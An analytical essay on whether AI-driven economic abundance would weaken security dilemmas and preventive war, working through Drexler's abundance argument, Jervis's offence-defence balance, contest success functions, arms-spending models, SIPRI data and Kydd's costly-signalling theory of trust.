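# Security Dilemmas and Preventive War in a World of AI-Enabled Abundance

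## What is the abundance argument, and what is a security dilemma?

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to be safe make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. All of them can end up poorer and in more danger, even if none of them wanted a fight. In a preventive war, a related concept, a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. In both cases states act out of fear, though people usually attribute such behavior to greed.

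Some writers expect advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work, to raise output by tens to thousands of times, a prospect known as AI-enabled abundance. They argue that if all states could be this rich, they would have little reason to fight over shares. This argument addresses wars driven by greed, but it is much less clear how far it applies to states that fight out of fear.

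### The abundance argument in numbers

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the argument in a 2018 London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and again in a 2024 essay of the same name. The title comes from economics, where a change is "Pareto-preferred" if at least one party gains and nobody loses. Drexler's "Paretotopia" is the set of futures in which nearly everyone is much better off.

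Drexler starts with two actors, A and B, who divide one unit of resources. While the total stays fixed, B loses whatever A gains. He measures each actor's utility by the logarithm of its resources, a common way to express the idea that an extra dollar matters less to the rich. On this scale, a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. If A's share grows from half to 90%, its utility rises by ln(0.9/0.5) = ln 1.8, or about 0.59. B's share falls from half to 10%, so its utility falls by ln 5, or about 1.61.

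Only a great deal of growth changes the comparison, which Drexler plots as curves. The figures below follow from his assumptions and measure every change from today's equal split.

| Total output | A's gain from a fair half | A's gain from taking 90% | B's change if A takes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| Up by 50% | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| Up a thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | +5.30 |

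With 50% growth, a grab more than doubles A's gain and leaves B worse off than it is now, so they still have much to fight over. With thousandfold growth, a fair half is already worth ln 1000 = 6.91 more than today, and a grab adds only 0.59 to that. Even B, left with a tenth, ends up 200 times as rich as it is now.

Drexler adds that greed is risky because trying to take nearly everything provokes a conflict that seeking a fair share would not. We can use the table to calculate how likely success must be to justify that risk. Suppose a failed grab leaves A with only what it has today. With 50% growth, A should try for 90% if it rates its chance of success above 41%. With thousandfold growth, that chance would need to be above 92%. If failure means a ruinous war, the required chance is even higher.

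Drexler admits a weakness in this argument in a footnote to the essay. Under logarithmic utility, going from 50% to 90% of the total is worth 0.59 whether the total is one unit or a thousand, so by the utility function alone, a larger total does not reduce the temptation. He replies that real people would be far keener to double their present income than to double a windfall of $100 million, so the value of an outcome depends on the position from which one judges it. The argument therefore works only if leaders view the whole expansion as a single step from today's position.

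That is a demanding condition. At 3.5% a year, Drexler's figure for ordinary world growth, a thousandfold rise takes about two hundred years. AI might make this far faster, but the growth could still come in stages. About seventeen successive rises of 50% make a thousandfold rise, and a government that judged each one from its latest position would face the middle row of the table every time. The version of the argument based on risk seems stronger, because it depends on what a government would lose in a failed grab, not on how small 0.59 feels. But it also requires the whole expansion to be at stake in one decision.

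The larger reservation concerns security. Drexler presents his model as one about resources only, and he grants that even if competition for resources vanished, its effects would persist indefinitely, because grievance, religion and security threats have long since become independent of it. He asserts that stable defence is possible even when one side has far more resources than the other, so one actor's resources need not threaten another. He leaves the full argument for another occasion, though he develops it a little in a later essay, *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*. He also calls security central to whether the good outcomes are possible at all.

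Every number in the table depends on the assumption that A gets to keep its half. A fair share is worth 6.91 to a state that nobody can attack or subdue. A state that is unsure of its safety has to calculate differently, and theorists of international politics have studied that calculation since long before AI.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

They start from anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of an authority above states to make and enforce laws, rather than chaos. Without such an authority, each state must protect itself.

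The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side under anarchy worry that others will attack or dominate them, so they acquire more power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure and compels them to prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry, even if neither side is malicious.

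The historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at a very similar idea at the same time. He wrote in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* that each side in the heat of a war sees only the enemy's sins, while a historian writing much later often finds that each side was half right and that a predicament had set them at cross-purposes. He came to call this predicament "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming it.

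Robert Jervis gives the fullest of the classic accounts in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He notes that a householder can put bars on the windows or move to a safer street without alarming the neighbors. States rarely have such options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also raid any coast and seize any colony. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was only partly right, because the British tended to overlook that the Royal Navy had always been able to threaten German trade and colonies.

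He also reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, while Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum therefore recommended building, without listing the possibility that neither side would build.

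Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to explain why states that want the same outcome can fail to reach it. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so a hunter would leave only if he doubted that the others would stay.

In these terms, Drexler's abundance makes the stag bigger, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Jervis's, that a share of the stag is worth 3, a rabbit 1, and waiting alone at one's post 0. A hunter should stay if he is more than one-third sure that his companions will too. If the stag is ten times larger, he needs to be only a little over 3% sure. Now suppose that a hunter whose companions desert him will die, and that this outcome is worth −100. He then has to be 98% sure of them with the small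 stag and 78% sure with the large one. The larger stag still reduces the confidence he needs, but by about a fifth rather than nine-tenths.

Jervis holds that this cost of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. He says prosperity can lower it, since well-fed people and resilient states can take a more relaxed view of threats, but the most a state can lose is its sovereignty. He allows that this loss matters less where the losing state's citizens share the winner's culture or expect to gain economically, and abundance might conceivably strengthen that expectation of gain. Abundance could also make the dilemma worse. Jervis notes that pressing domestic needs hold down arms spending, and a state a thousand times richer would have fewer of those needs.

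### What makes the dilemma better or worse

Anarchy is more or less constant, yet some periods are far more dangerous than others. Jervis traces much of the difference to two variables.

One of them is the offence-defence balance, which compares the cost of attacking successfully with the cost of stopping the attack. Suppose 50 cents of new defence cancels each dollar of a rival's new arms. If one state adds $100 million, its neighbour restores its own safety with $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and total new spending stays below $200 million. If it instead takes $1.50 to cancel each dollar, the additions grow from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million, and the arms race has no natural end. The balance also affects whether states, with the forces they already have, do better to strike first or to absorb an attack. When striking first is better, a crisis can turn into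 a war.

Geography and technology largely set the balance between attack and defence. Oceans, mountains and trenches help the defender, while mobile heavy guns help the attacker. No state can block an all-out nuclear attack, but Jervis argues that nuclear weapons still work much like a strong defence if each side has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Such forces were also cheap when he wrote, as the United States spent less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself.

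The other variable is distinguishability, or whether outsiders can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. If they can, a security-seeking state (one that wants only to keep what it has) can arm itself in a way that a greedy state would not, so others can tell the two apart. Other states also get some warning of an attack, since an aggressor must first build offensive weapons. Some statesmen have denied that the distinction exists. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that it depends on which end of the weapon you are looking at. Anti-aircraft missiles support his point, because they look purely defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis concedes that nobody can draw a sharp line but insists that there are clear cases on either side of it. Forts, for example, are defensive because they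 cannot be moved into a neighbour's territory.

Taken together, the two variables give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous. Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | A milder dilemma. Most of history, with forts and mobile armies side by side |
| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Missile submarines that an enemy can easily hunt down | Doubly stable. Missile submarines that nobody can find |

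In the top left cell, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same reason to use them early, because attacking is the best way to protect what they have. The top right cell is less dangerous. A state still cannot tell whether a neighbour's new army is meant for attack or defence, but it can restore its safety for less than the neighbour spent and does not have to hurry.

A submarine that carries nuclear missiles can destroy cities in retaliation but is of little use for destroying other submarines. Hunting submarines takes different equipment, so a state can show restraint by not buying it. As long as that equipment works badly, each side can build as many missile submarines as it likes and the other need not respond. If it worked well, even a state with no wish to expand might want it to protect its own cities, and might not understand why its rival was alarmed. Jervis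 thought this case unlikely and offered it as a hypothetical.

Before 1914, European leaders believed that attack had a large advantage, which put them in the most dangerous of Jervis's four situations. In fact, trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defender, and Jervis argues that leaders who understood this would have been in the safest one. States act on what they believe the balance between attack and defence to be, and they can be badly wrong about it for years.

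### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Preventive and pre-emptive attacks arise from different fears, though people often use the two words as synonyms in everyday speech. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy will strike within days or hours, and the motive depends on the advantage of moving first. In the summer of 1914, each side thought that whoever moved first could push deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew that the other thought so. Where defence has the advantage, the motive disappears. As Jervis puts it, a state that expects an attack then prepares to receive it, because striking first would waste its forces.

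A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now, so it needs no sign that the enemy is planning anything. The fear behind such an attack arises from a problem that Jervis lists before the security dilemma: leaders who sincerely accept the existing order cannot bind their successors, or even their own later selves, to accept it. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck likened preventive war to "committing suicide from fear of death", but he also said that no government which regarded war as inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment. The British theorist Martin Wight, in *Gain, Fear and Glory*, also discusses fear as a cause of preventive war, and describes it as a rational apprehension of an evil that may or may not come, rather than panic.

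In a footnote to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler himself warns that if one power became confident of winning a race for decisive AI advantage, an adversary might see an existential threat that called for a "preemptive strike". Under the definitions used here, such a strike would be preventive, because the adversary would be responding to the position it expected to be in later, not to signs of an imminent attack.

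Neither definition includes how rich the two sides are. But material need and fear do mix in practice. Jervis explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly by its need for secure wartime supplies, a motive that guaranteed access to those supplies would have removed. Which of these fears depend on scarcity?

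## Why does greater wealth for all not settle who is stronger?

The fear of being weaker than a rival has little to do with scarcity, because military strength is relative. A country can feed and house its people better whatever its neighbours do, but its chance of winning a war depends on their forces as well as its own. If all of those forces grow together, no country's chances need change.

### Strength as a ratio

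Economists model conflict between two rivals with a contest success function, a formula that turns their efforts into their chances of winning. In the simplest version, a state with forces A defeats a state with forces B with probability p = A/(A+B). The economist Gordon Tullock used this type of formula in 1980 to study lobbying, and according to *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, it is now the standard choice in economic models of conflict. With forces of 3 against 2, the larger side's chance of winning is 3/5, or 60%. Multiplying both forces by 1,000, to 3,000 against 2,000, leaves that chance at 60%.

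A more general version of the formula raises A and B to a power m, which measures how much superior force matters. With m = 2, a side with 3 units of force against 2 has a 69% chance of winning, and for very large m the bigger side is almost certain to win. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, suggests that m was higher for the big armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe. Whatever the value of m, multiplying both forces by a thousand leaves each side's chance of winning the same.

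The ratio formula assumes that only the ratio of the two forces matters, so it can't count as evidence that this is true of real wars. Jia and colleagues suspect that economists favour the ratio form largely because this property makes the mathematics convenient. Hirshleifer (1989) set out the main alternative in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, where the chance of winning depends on the absolute gap between the two forces: p = 1/(1 + e^(k(B−A))), where k measures how much each unit of the gap counts. With k = 0.04, a value he uses in his examples, 3 against 2 gives the larger side a 51% chance, while 3,000 against 2,000 makes it practically certain to win. If that formula is closer to the truth, proportional growth on both sides makes the weaker state's position far worse.

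Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited fighting on an open, uniform battlefield where both sides are well informed. He preferred the difference form for wars with sanctuaries, poor information and victors who tire or get distracted, and most real wars are more like these.

His formula does allow peace between two unarmed states, which the ratio form rules out. Under the ratio form, if neither side has any weapons, the smallest armed force raises its owner's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so somebody will always arm. Under the difference form with k = 0.04, the first unit of arms adds only one percentage point. If the prize is worth 100 units, that point is worth the one unit it costs, and both sides can stay unarmed. But if the prize is worth 1,000 units, the first unit of arms is worth ten times its cost. Abundance that raises the value of what is at stake, relative to the price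 of a weapon, could end a peace that held when both sides were poor.

### Advantage and security

In all these formulas the two sides' chances add up to 100%, so one state's gain is the other's loss. Military advantage is zero-sum in this sense, but security isn't, because a security-seeking state only needs its rival to fail and doesn't have to win a war itself.

To represent security, we need a formula in which a war can end without a winner. Jia and colleagues describe two. In one, a state's chance of conquering the other is A/(A+cB), where A is its own forces, B is the other state's forces, and c is greater than 1. With equal forces and c = 9, each side has a 10% chance of conquering the other, and there is an 80% chance of stalemate. Both are much safer than if each had a 50% chance of being conquered, and their safety is the same at any level of wealth. The parameter c roughly corresponds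 to Jervis's offence-defence balance, and nothing in the formula makes it rise with output.

The other formula adds a fixed obstacle S, so the chance of conquest is A/(S+A+B). Jia and colleagues suggest thinking of S as the constant effort of a third contestant, Nature. An ocean or a mountain range might be an example. The table compares the formulas with S = 5.

| Formula | Forces of 3 against 2 | Forces of 3,000 against 2,000 |
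|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Larger side 60%, smaller side 40% | The same |
| Difference, k = 0.04 | 51% and 49% | Larger side almost certain to win |
| Ratio with strong defence, c = 9 | 14% and 7%, stalemate 79% | The same |
| Ratio with a fixed obstacle of 5 | 30% and 20%, stalemate 50% | 60% and 40%, stalemate 0.1% |

The bottom row is the worrying one because it shows how shared growth can make both sides less safe. Two states that an ocean protects from each other's small fleets may lose that protection once both can afford fleets a thousand times larger, leaving each more able to conquer the other. Some obstacles to conquest, most obviously nuclear forces that can survive a surprise attack, may not shrink in this way.

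### Guns and butter

Rich states could still choose not to spend their new wealth on weapons. Powell (1993) modelled this choice in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, where two states repeatedly decide whether to attack and how to divide their resources between military power and the things they value for their own sake. Powell identified conditions under which neither state ever attacks, but even then both must keep deciding how much to arm.

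Arms also matter to states that expect never to use them. In the model in Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arms influence how states resolve disputes, as well as deterring attack or taking territory. Skaperdas's model shows why. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what two states are contesting. A state with a 60% chance of winning can expect 48% of the original total from fighting, but 60% from a peaceful division that matches the odds. Its rival can expect 32% from war and 40% from the deal. Both should therefore settle, on terms determined by the size of their forces.

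The following example does not come from any of these works. Two equal states each have output Y, spend a share s of it on arms, and consume the rest, (1−s)Y. Each state's welfare is the logarithm of its consumption plus v times p, where p is its chance of winning under the ratio formula and v is how much it values certain victory over certain defeat. Let v = 0.2, so a state would give up about 18% of its consumption to turn certain defeat into certain victory. That is a small sacrifice for national survival, but not an absurdly small one if war is unlikely.

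Slightly raising the share of output spent on arms, s, lowers a state's welfare by 1/(1−s) per unit of share. When both states spend the same, the increase also brings a gain of v/(4s) per unit. Each state stops adding arms when the loss equals the gain, which gives s = v/(4+v), or 0.2/4.2, about 4.8%. This share does not depend on output, so if both states become a thousand times richer, both buy a thousand times more arms, and each still has a 50% chance of winning.

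Suppose extra consumption loses value faster than the logarithm implies, so that consuming c is worth −1/c. This might describe people who already have nearly everything they want. Once a state is ten times richer, giving up 10% of its consumption hurts it only a tenth as much as before, but the same proportional lead over its rival is worth just as much.

| Output of each state | Share on arms, logarithm | Share on arms, −1/c | Consumption, −1/c |
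|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.6% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 27% | 7.3 |
| 100 | 4.8% | 64% | 36 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 87% | 132 |

People still end up far richer, even in the bottom row. But satiation, which ought to weaken greed, also means that giving up consumption to buy arms reduces welfare less, so the states buy many more of them. Satiation weakens the case for an arms agreement too. If both states gave up all their arms, their chances would stay equal and their consumption would rise, but the welfare gain falls from about 0.048 at an output of 1 to 0.007 at an output of 1,000.

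This result depends heavily on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If it falls more slowly than the logarithm implies (say, if welfare is twice the square root of consumption), tenfold growth cuts the arms share from 4.9% to 1.6%. So in this model arms spending shrinks relative to output only if people still want more goods quite badly, which is a difficulty for the view that abundance will bring peace by satisfying them.

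The example also holds v fixed. If v reflects the loot a greedy state hopes to win, abundance may well reduce it. But in the −1/c version, v would have to fall to a tenth just to keep the arms share at 4.6% after tenfold growth. It's hard to see why becoming rich would reduce v at all if it reflects a state's wish to remain independent.

### When one state grows faster

So far both rivals have grown at the same rate. Suppose instead that AI raises one state's growth to 30% a year while the other stays at 3%. The 30% is an assumption, not a forecast. But even at that rate, output would take almost nine years to rise tenfold, and a tenfold rise is at the lower end of what writers on abundance have in mind.

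After ten years, the fast state's output has grown to 13.8 times its starting level and the slow state's to 1.34 times, so two states that began as equals now differ by slightly more than ten to one. To match its rival's forces, the slow state has to spend about ten times as large a share of its output, or 31% if the rival spends 3%. If the rival spends 10%, the slow state can't match it even by spending everything it produces. If both keep spending 3%, the slow state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9%, although it is a third richer than before.

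In the logarithmic version of the example, the slow state wouldn't try to keep up. An extra unit of arms changes the odds less in a lopsided contest, so both states cut their arms spending to about 1.6% of output. The slow state accepts its 9% and is still better off by its own measure, since its extra consumption outweighs its weaker position. This supports the abundance argument, but the result depends on v staying at 0.2 as the rival pulls ahead. A government that came to see its independence as at stake would value its military position much more, and it might prefer to fight before the gap opened.

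Faster growth doesn't always bring more power. In Skaperdas's basic model, two countries arm to contest their combined civilian output, and the country that is better at producing civilian goods makes fewer weapons, because it gives up more goods for each one. If it is four times as productive as its rival, and its chance of winning equals its share of the weapons, it makes half as many weapons and has a one-in-three chance of winning. Skaperdas points to the many settled, productive states that fell to invaders from Central Asia, but he warns against taking the result literally. The result also depends on the productivity gain not extending to weapons, and AI that can run a car factory could presumably run a drone factory.

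The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) publishes military spending both in dollars and as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). Dividing the first by the second gives a GDP of roughly $31 trillion for the United States, $20 trillion for China and $115 trillion for the world. If the United States grew at 30% a year and everyone else at 3%, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined in a little over four years. China would need nearly seven years if it were the one growing at 30%.

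These calculations depend heavily on how long the lead lasts. If the slow state also reaches 30% growth, but three years late, the gap stops widening at about two to one. To match its rival's spending, the slow state then has to devote twice the share of its output, which is a heavy burden but one that states have carried before. How quickly AI-driven growth spreads may therefore matter more to the balance of power than the growth rate itself.

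### What states actually spend

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to SIPRI, 41% more than in 2016 after inflation. The world grew richer over that period, but military spending grew faster, rising from 2.2% to 2.5% of world output.

China is a useful test of the worked example because its economy has grown so much. Its military spending rose by 62% in real terms between 2016 and 2025, and SIPRI estimates that it was 1.7% of GDP in both years. The logarithmic version predicts a constant share. The −1/c version, set to start at 1.7%, predicts a rise to about 2.7% for the same growth. Nine years of data from one country can't show what would happen after hundredfold growth, but they don't support the table's more alarming −1/c column.

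Threats seem to explain military spending much better than wealth does. Over the same period, Ukraine's spending rose from 3.7% of GDP to 40%, Poland's from 1.9% to 4.5% and Germany's from 1.1% to 2.3%. Japan, citing China and North Korea, reached 1.4%, its highest since 1958. Switzerland, one of the richest countries, spends 0.8%. In the example's terms, these states differ mainly in v, which can change very quickly after an invasion.

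In 2025, 23 of NATO's 32 members spent at least 2% of GDP on their militaries. Some governments plan to spend more. Germany has pledged to spend 3.5% by 2029, and Taiwan's government aims for 5% by 2030, up from 2.1% in 2025. SIPRI researcher Xiao Liang expects world military spending will probably keep growing through 2026 and beyond because of current crises and states' long-term targets, according to a SIPRI press release that the Asia Pacific Defence Reporter reproduced.

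The United States, the largest spender, is a partial exception. Its military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, to $954 billion, mainly because it approved no new military aid for Ukraine. China's spending rose, so US spending went from 3.2 times China's to 2.8 times in one year. If a year's budget were a good measure of a country's forces, the simple ratio formula would put the American chance of winning at 74%, down from 76%.

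### From money to forces

Military budgets are not a very good guide to who will win a war. Iran spent $7.4 billion on its military in 2025, and the United States spent about 129 times as much. With m = 1, the ratio formula would give Iran less than a 1% chance of winning. The two countries went to war in 2026, and Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and film-maker, calls the outcome a stalemate or a strategic victory for Iran. His essay is an opinion piece, others may judge the war differently, and the United States did not commit its whole military to it. Even so, few people relying on a formula based on budgets would have expected a dispute about who won.

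*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson 2026) argues that the United States is bad at turning money into weapons. Its forces rely on crewed ships, aircraft and tanks that are very expensive and easy to destroy, and on missiles that cost millions of dollars each and are produced in the hundreds or thousands a year. Ukraine, by Ferguson's figures, produces 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. Even at the lower rate, it could make in a month the 300,000 drones that a December 2025 US plan aimed for by 2027. Ferguson lists drone factories, AI systems and training data among the sources of military power, but thinks the most important may be a government's ability to put them to use despite resistance from established industries and the armed services.

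Politics also limits how much of its wealth a state spends on its military. Germany could afford a larger army long before it paid for one, but its constitutional "debt brake" restricted borrowing. In 2025 Germany exempted military spending above 1% of GDP from that rule. Even money that a legislature has approved can take years to spend. SIPRI reports that the US Defense Department received $127 billion in extra funds for Ukraine-related support between 2022 and 2025 and had paid out only $65.1 billion by the end of 2025. Russia has raised its military budget to 20% of government spending, while the civilian part of its social budget has shrunk every year since 2022.

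Delays of this kind could reassure a state that is falling behind, since a rival would need time to turn sudden wealth into an army. Advanced AI might shorten these delays by designing weapons and running factories. Ferguson argues that weapons without crews can be smaller, cheaper and disposable, and he expects governments unwilling to lose soldiers to use machines instead. A state that fights with machines needs fewer recruits and less public tolerance of casualties, so the size of its forces would depend more directly on its economic output than it does now. A lead in growth would then become a military lead sooner, and the slower-growing state would have less time to respond.

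## Which motives for conflict can abundance satisfy?

How much a state has to fear from a faster-growing rival depends on what the rival wants. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), the political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes two reasons states expand. A greedy state would take from others even if it felt safe, while a security-seeking state expands only out of fear, for example by seizing a buffer zone. Glaser chose the word "greedy" because the usual labels, "expansionist" and "aggressive", could describe either kind of state.

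A state can be both greedy and insecure, which complicates the choice of policy. Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor* that the standard policy towards a greedy state is deterrence, while an insecure state poses a harder problem. Restraint may still help with a rival that is both, because the benefit of calming its fears can outweigh the harm of giving up some military strength. Glaser thinks one-sided concessions to a greedy state that already feels safe are always a mistake.

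### Greed that wealth does not satisfy

Drexler's abundance argument works best for greed for material goods. If AI can make a cheap substitute for oil, a state has less reason to seize an oilfield. But states also fight over particular places, ideology and who dominates whom. Greater output can't give two rival states the same holy city or make both of them the strongest.

Drexler acknowledges part of this in *Coercive Cooperation*, which assigns payoffs to cooperating and to seeking domination. Each side gets 95 if both cooperate. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. A state would therefore gain five points by seeking domination if the other side did not respond. Drexler answers that no state willingly accepts subordination, so the real alternative to cooperation is a race that could end anywhere between 100 and −100. In a footnote, he concedes that the five-point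 gap measures only material welfare and may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary or reclaiming "sacred national soil".

That concession matters a good deal. Suppose a race ends in either victory, worth 100, or defeat, worth −100. A state would then need more than a 97.5% chance of winning to prefer the race to a guaranteed payoff of 95. If recovering lost territory raised the value of victory to 300, a 49% chance would be enough.

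Wealth may even make such aims easier to pursue. Satiated people would object less to paying for a conquest, just as they objected less to paying for arms, and a government that wants to spread its creed would have more money to do so.

Scholars dispute how many states are greedy. In *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, Rendall (2022) argues that theorists struggle to explain reckless aggression, such as Russia's war on Ukraine, because they assume that states pursue security. He thinks states can survive under many policies, so competition need not weed out reckless ones. In *Assumption #1*, Ashford (2021) finds remarkably limited evidence for the common belief that aggressive states bent on changing the international order cause great-power competition. She regards China's intentions as an open question.

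### Fear without any greedy states

Randall Schweller, another political scientist, objected in 1996 that the theory of the security dilemma leaves out greedy states, even though the dilemma depends on them. If every state wanted only to keep what it had, states would have little to fear. If a greedy state does exist, its neighbours are right to arm, so he sees no tragic misunderstanding. On this view, abundance could end the problem by satisfying greedy states.

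The usual reply is that a security seeker arms because it can't rule out that its rival is greedy, and it may do so even if no greedy state exists. Andrew Kydd built a theory on this idea, which he developed most fully in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He defines trust as the probability that a state assigns to its rival being a security seeker, meaning a state that would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

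To illustrate how much trust a state may need, we can assign a security seeker a payoff of 10 if neither side arms, 8 if only it arms, 2 if both arm and −20 if only its rival arms. A greedy rival always arms, and we assume for now that a security-seeking rival does not.

Compared with arming, holding back leaves the state 22 worse off if its rival is greedy (−20 instead of 2) and only 2 better off if its rival is a security seeker (10 instead of 8). Because the possible loss is eleven times the possible gain, the state should hold back only if it is at least 92% sure that its rival is a security seeker. Two security seekers that are each only 90% sure of this will therefore both arm.

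Now let abundance add 20 to some of these outcomes.

| | Both hold back | Only it arms | Both arm | Only the rival arms | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No abundance** | 10 | 8 | 2 | −20 | 92% |
| **Abundance only if both hold back** | 30 | 8 | 2 | −20 | 50% |
| **Abundance in every case but defeat** | 30 | 28 | 22 | −20 | 95% |
| **Abundance in every case** | 30 | 28 | 22 | 0 | 92% |

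If both states must hold back to become rich, the gain from restraint rises to 22, and each needs only 50% trust that the other will hold back. If abundance arrives whether or not they arm, and only a defeated state misses out, the required trust rises to 95% because defeat means losing more. If even a defeated state shares in the abundance, the required trust does not change. The same increase in wealth can therefore reduce fear, increase it or leave it unchanged, depending on which outcomes bring that wealth.

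Abundance might depend on restraint when it comes from joint projects or trade that each side could cut off if the other armed. Growth from AI systems and factories that a state can run entirely at home looks more like the bottom two rows. A threat to withhold abundance would also have to be believable, and carrying it out would presumably hurt the state that made it.

Abundance could also help by making greedy states rarer, though a small improvement might not change anyone's behaviour. With the original payoffs, cutting the chance that a rival is greedy from 20% to 10% would not stop a state from arming, because it arms whenever that chance is above about 8%.

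These two effects overlap. Suppose a mildly greedy state gets 10 from arming alone and 8 if it and its rival both hold back. If mutual restraint brings it another 20, it gets 28 from holding back with its rival and 10 from arming alone, so it too has reason to hold back. But it still wants what its neighbour has, and its restraint would last only as long as the extra 20 did. If it gets the 20 whether or not it arms, it gets 28 from mutual restraint and 30 from arming alone, so it arms as before.

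The analysis so far has assumed that a security-seeking rival always holds back. This is optimistic, because the rival is making the same calculation and may arm out of doubt about the first state. Suppose a state is 96% sure that its rival is a security seeker, but only 90% sure that such a rival would dare to hold back. Its overall confidence that the rival will hold back is about 86%, so it arms. Glaser similarly argues that to end the dilemma, the rival must know both that the state wants only security and that the state does not fear the rival, because even a pure security seeker might attack out of fear.

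### How a state can earn trust

A promise to hold back proves little, because a greedy state would make it too. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied costly signals, which are actions that a greedy state would be unwilling to imitate. These signals work because a greedy state loses more by holding back. Both types of state suffer if a rival takes advantage of their restraint, but only a greedy state also gives up a conquest it wanted. A security seeker may therefore accept a risk that a greedy state would refuse.

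Offensive realists think that anarchy drives states to compete for power whatever their intentions. They see a "Goldilocks problem" with concessions, because a greedy state will make small ones to deceive others, and a frightened security seeker won't dare to make large ones.

We can extend the example to find the middle ground. Suppose each state thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is greedy, and that greedy states are the mildly greedy kind described above. Before the main decision, the two states face a smaller version of it, with every payoff reduced in proportion. If the early decision is worth less than a third as much as the main one, a greedy state gains by holding back at first and exploiting its rival's trust later. If it is worth more than two-fifths as much, even a security seeker will arm. Between a third and two-fifths, only security seekers hold back, so two of them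 can recognise each other and hold back again in the main decision.

Kydd claimed in the 2005 book that states which want only security can find suitable signals "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This holds in the example, but the range of suitable signals can be very narrow. If each state starts out 10% sure that the other wants only security, the early decision has to be worth between 4.0% and 4.1% of the main one, a range no government could judge. Strong greed can remove the range. If each state starts out 50% sure, and arming alone is worth 14 to the greedy state instead of 10, there is no size of early decision at which only security seekers hold back. This fits the condition in Kydd's earlier paper that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

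His main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without waiting for the West to do the same. A government that hoped to overrun Western Europe would hardly have given up those tanks. Because the Soviet Union kept its nuclear forces, the cuts reduced its ability to attack much more than its safety, which is roughly what a good signal requires.

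People may respond to such signals less than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play a two-round version of Kydd's game for small sums of money. The computer assigned each player to be a security seeker or greedy, and showed each player only the odds that the other was a security seeker. The first round ranged from a fifth to twice the size of the second.

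The signals worked in the direction Kydd expected. Security seekers made up less than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round when its stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. Pairs of security seekers did best when the stakes were in between. But even with two-in-three odds that the other player was a security seeker, these pairs cooperated in the final round at most 54% of the time. With one-in-three odds, they cooperated only 20% to 40% of the time, even at middling stakes.

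Played once, the final round of this game has a trust threshold of 50%, the same as in the table's most favourable row. Players at two-in-three odds were well above it, but many still didn't cooperate. In one setting, security seekers who cooperated in the first round earned 91 cents on average, while those who defected earned 65 cents. The defectors also guessed the other player's type correctly only 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that governments may reason more carefully than students playing for a dollar, but making restraint more profitable may still change behaviour less than the calculations imply.

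### Would arming in a rich world reveal greed?

If everyone can be rich and safe, a state that keeps arming raises questions about its motives. Drexler suggests that a state signals possible hostile intent if it rejects mutual security while understanding that it is feasible.

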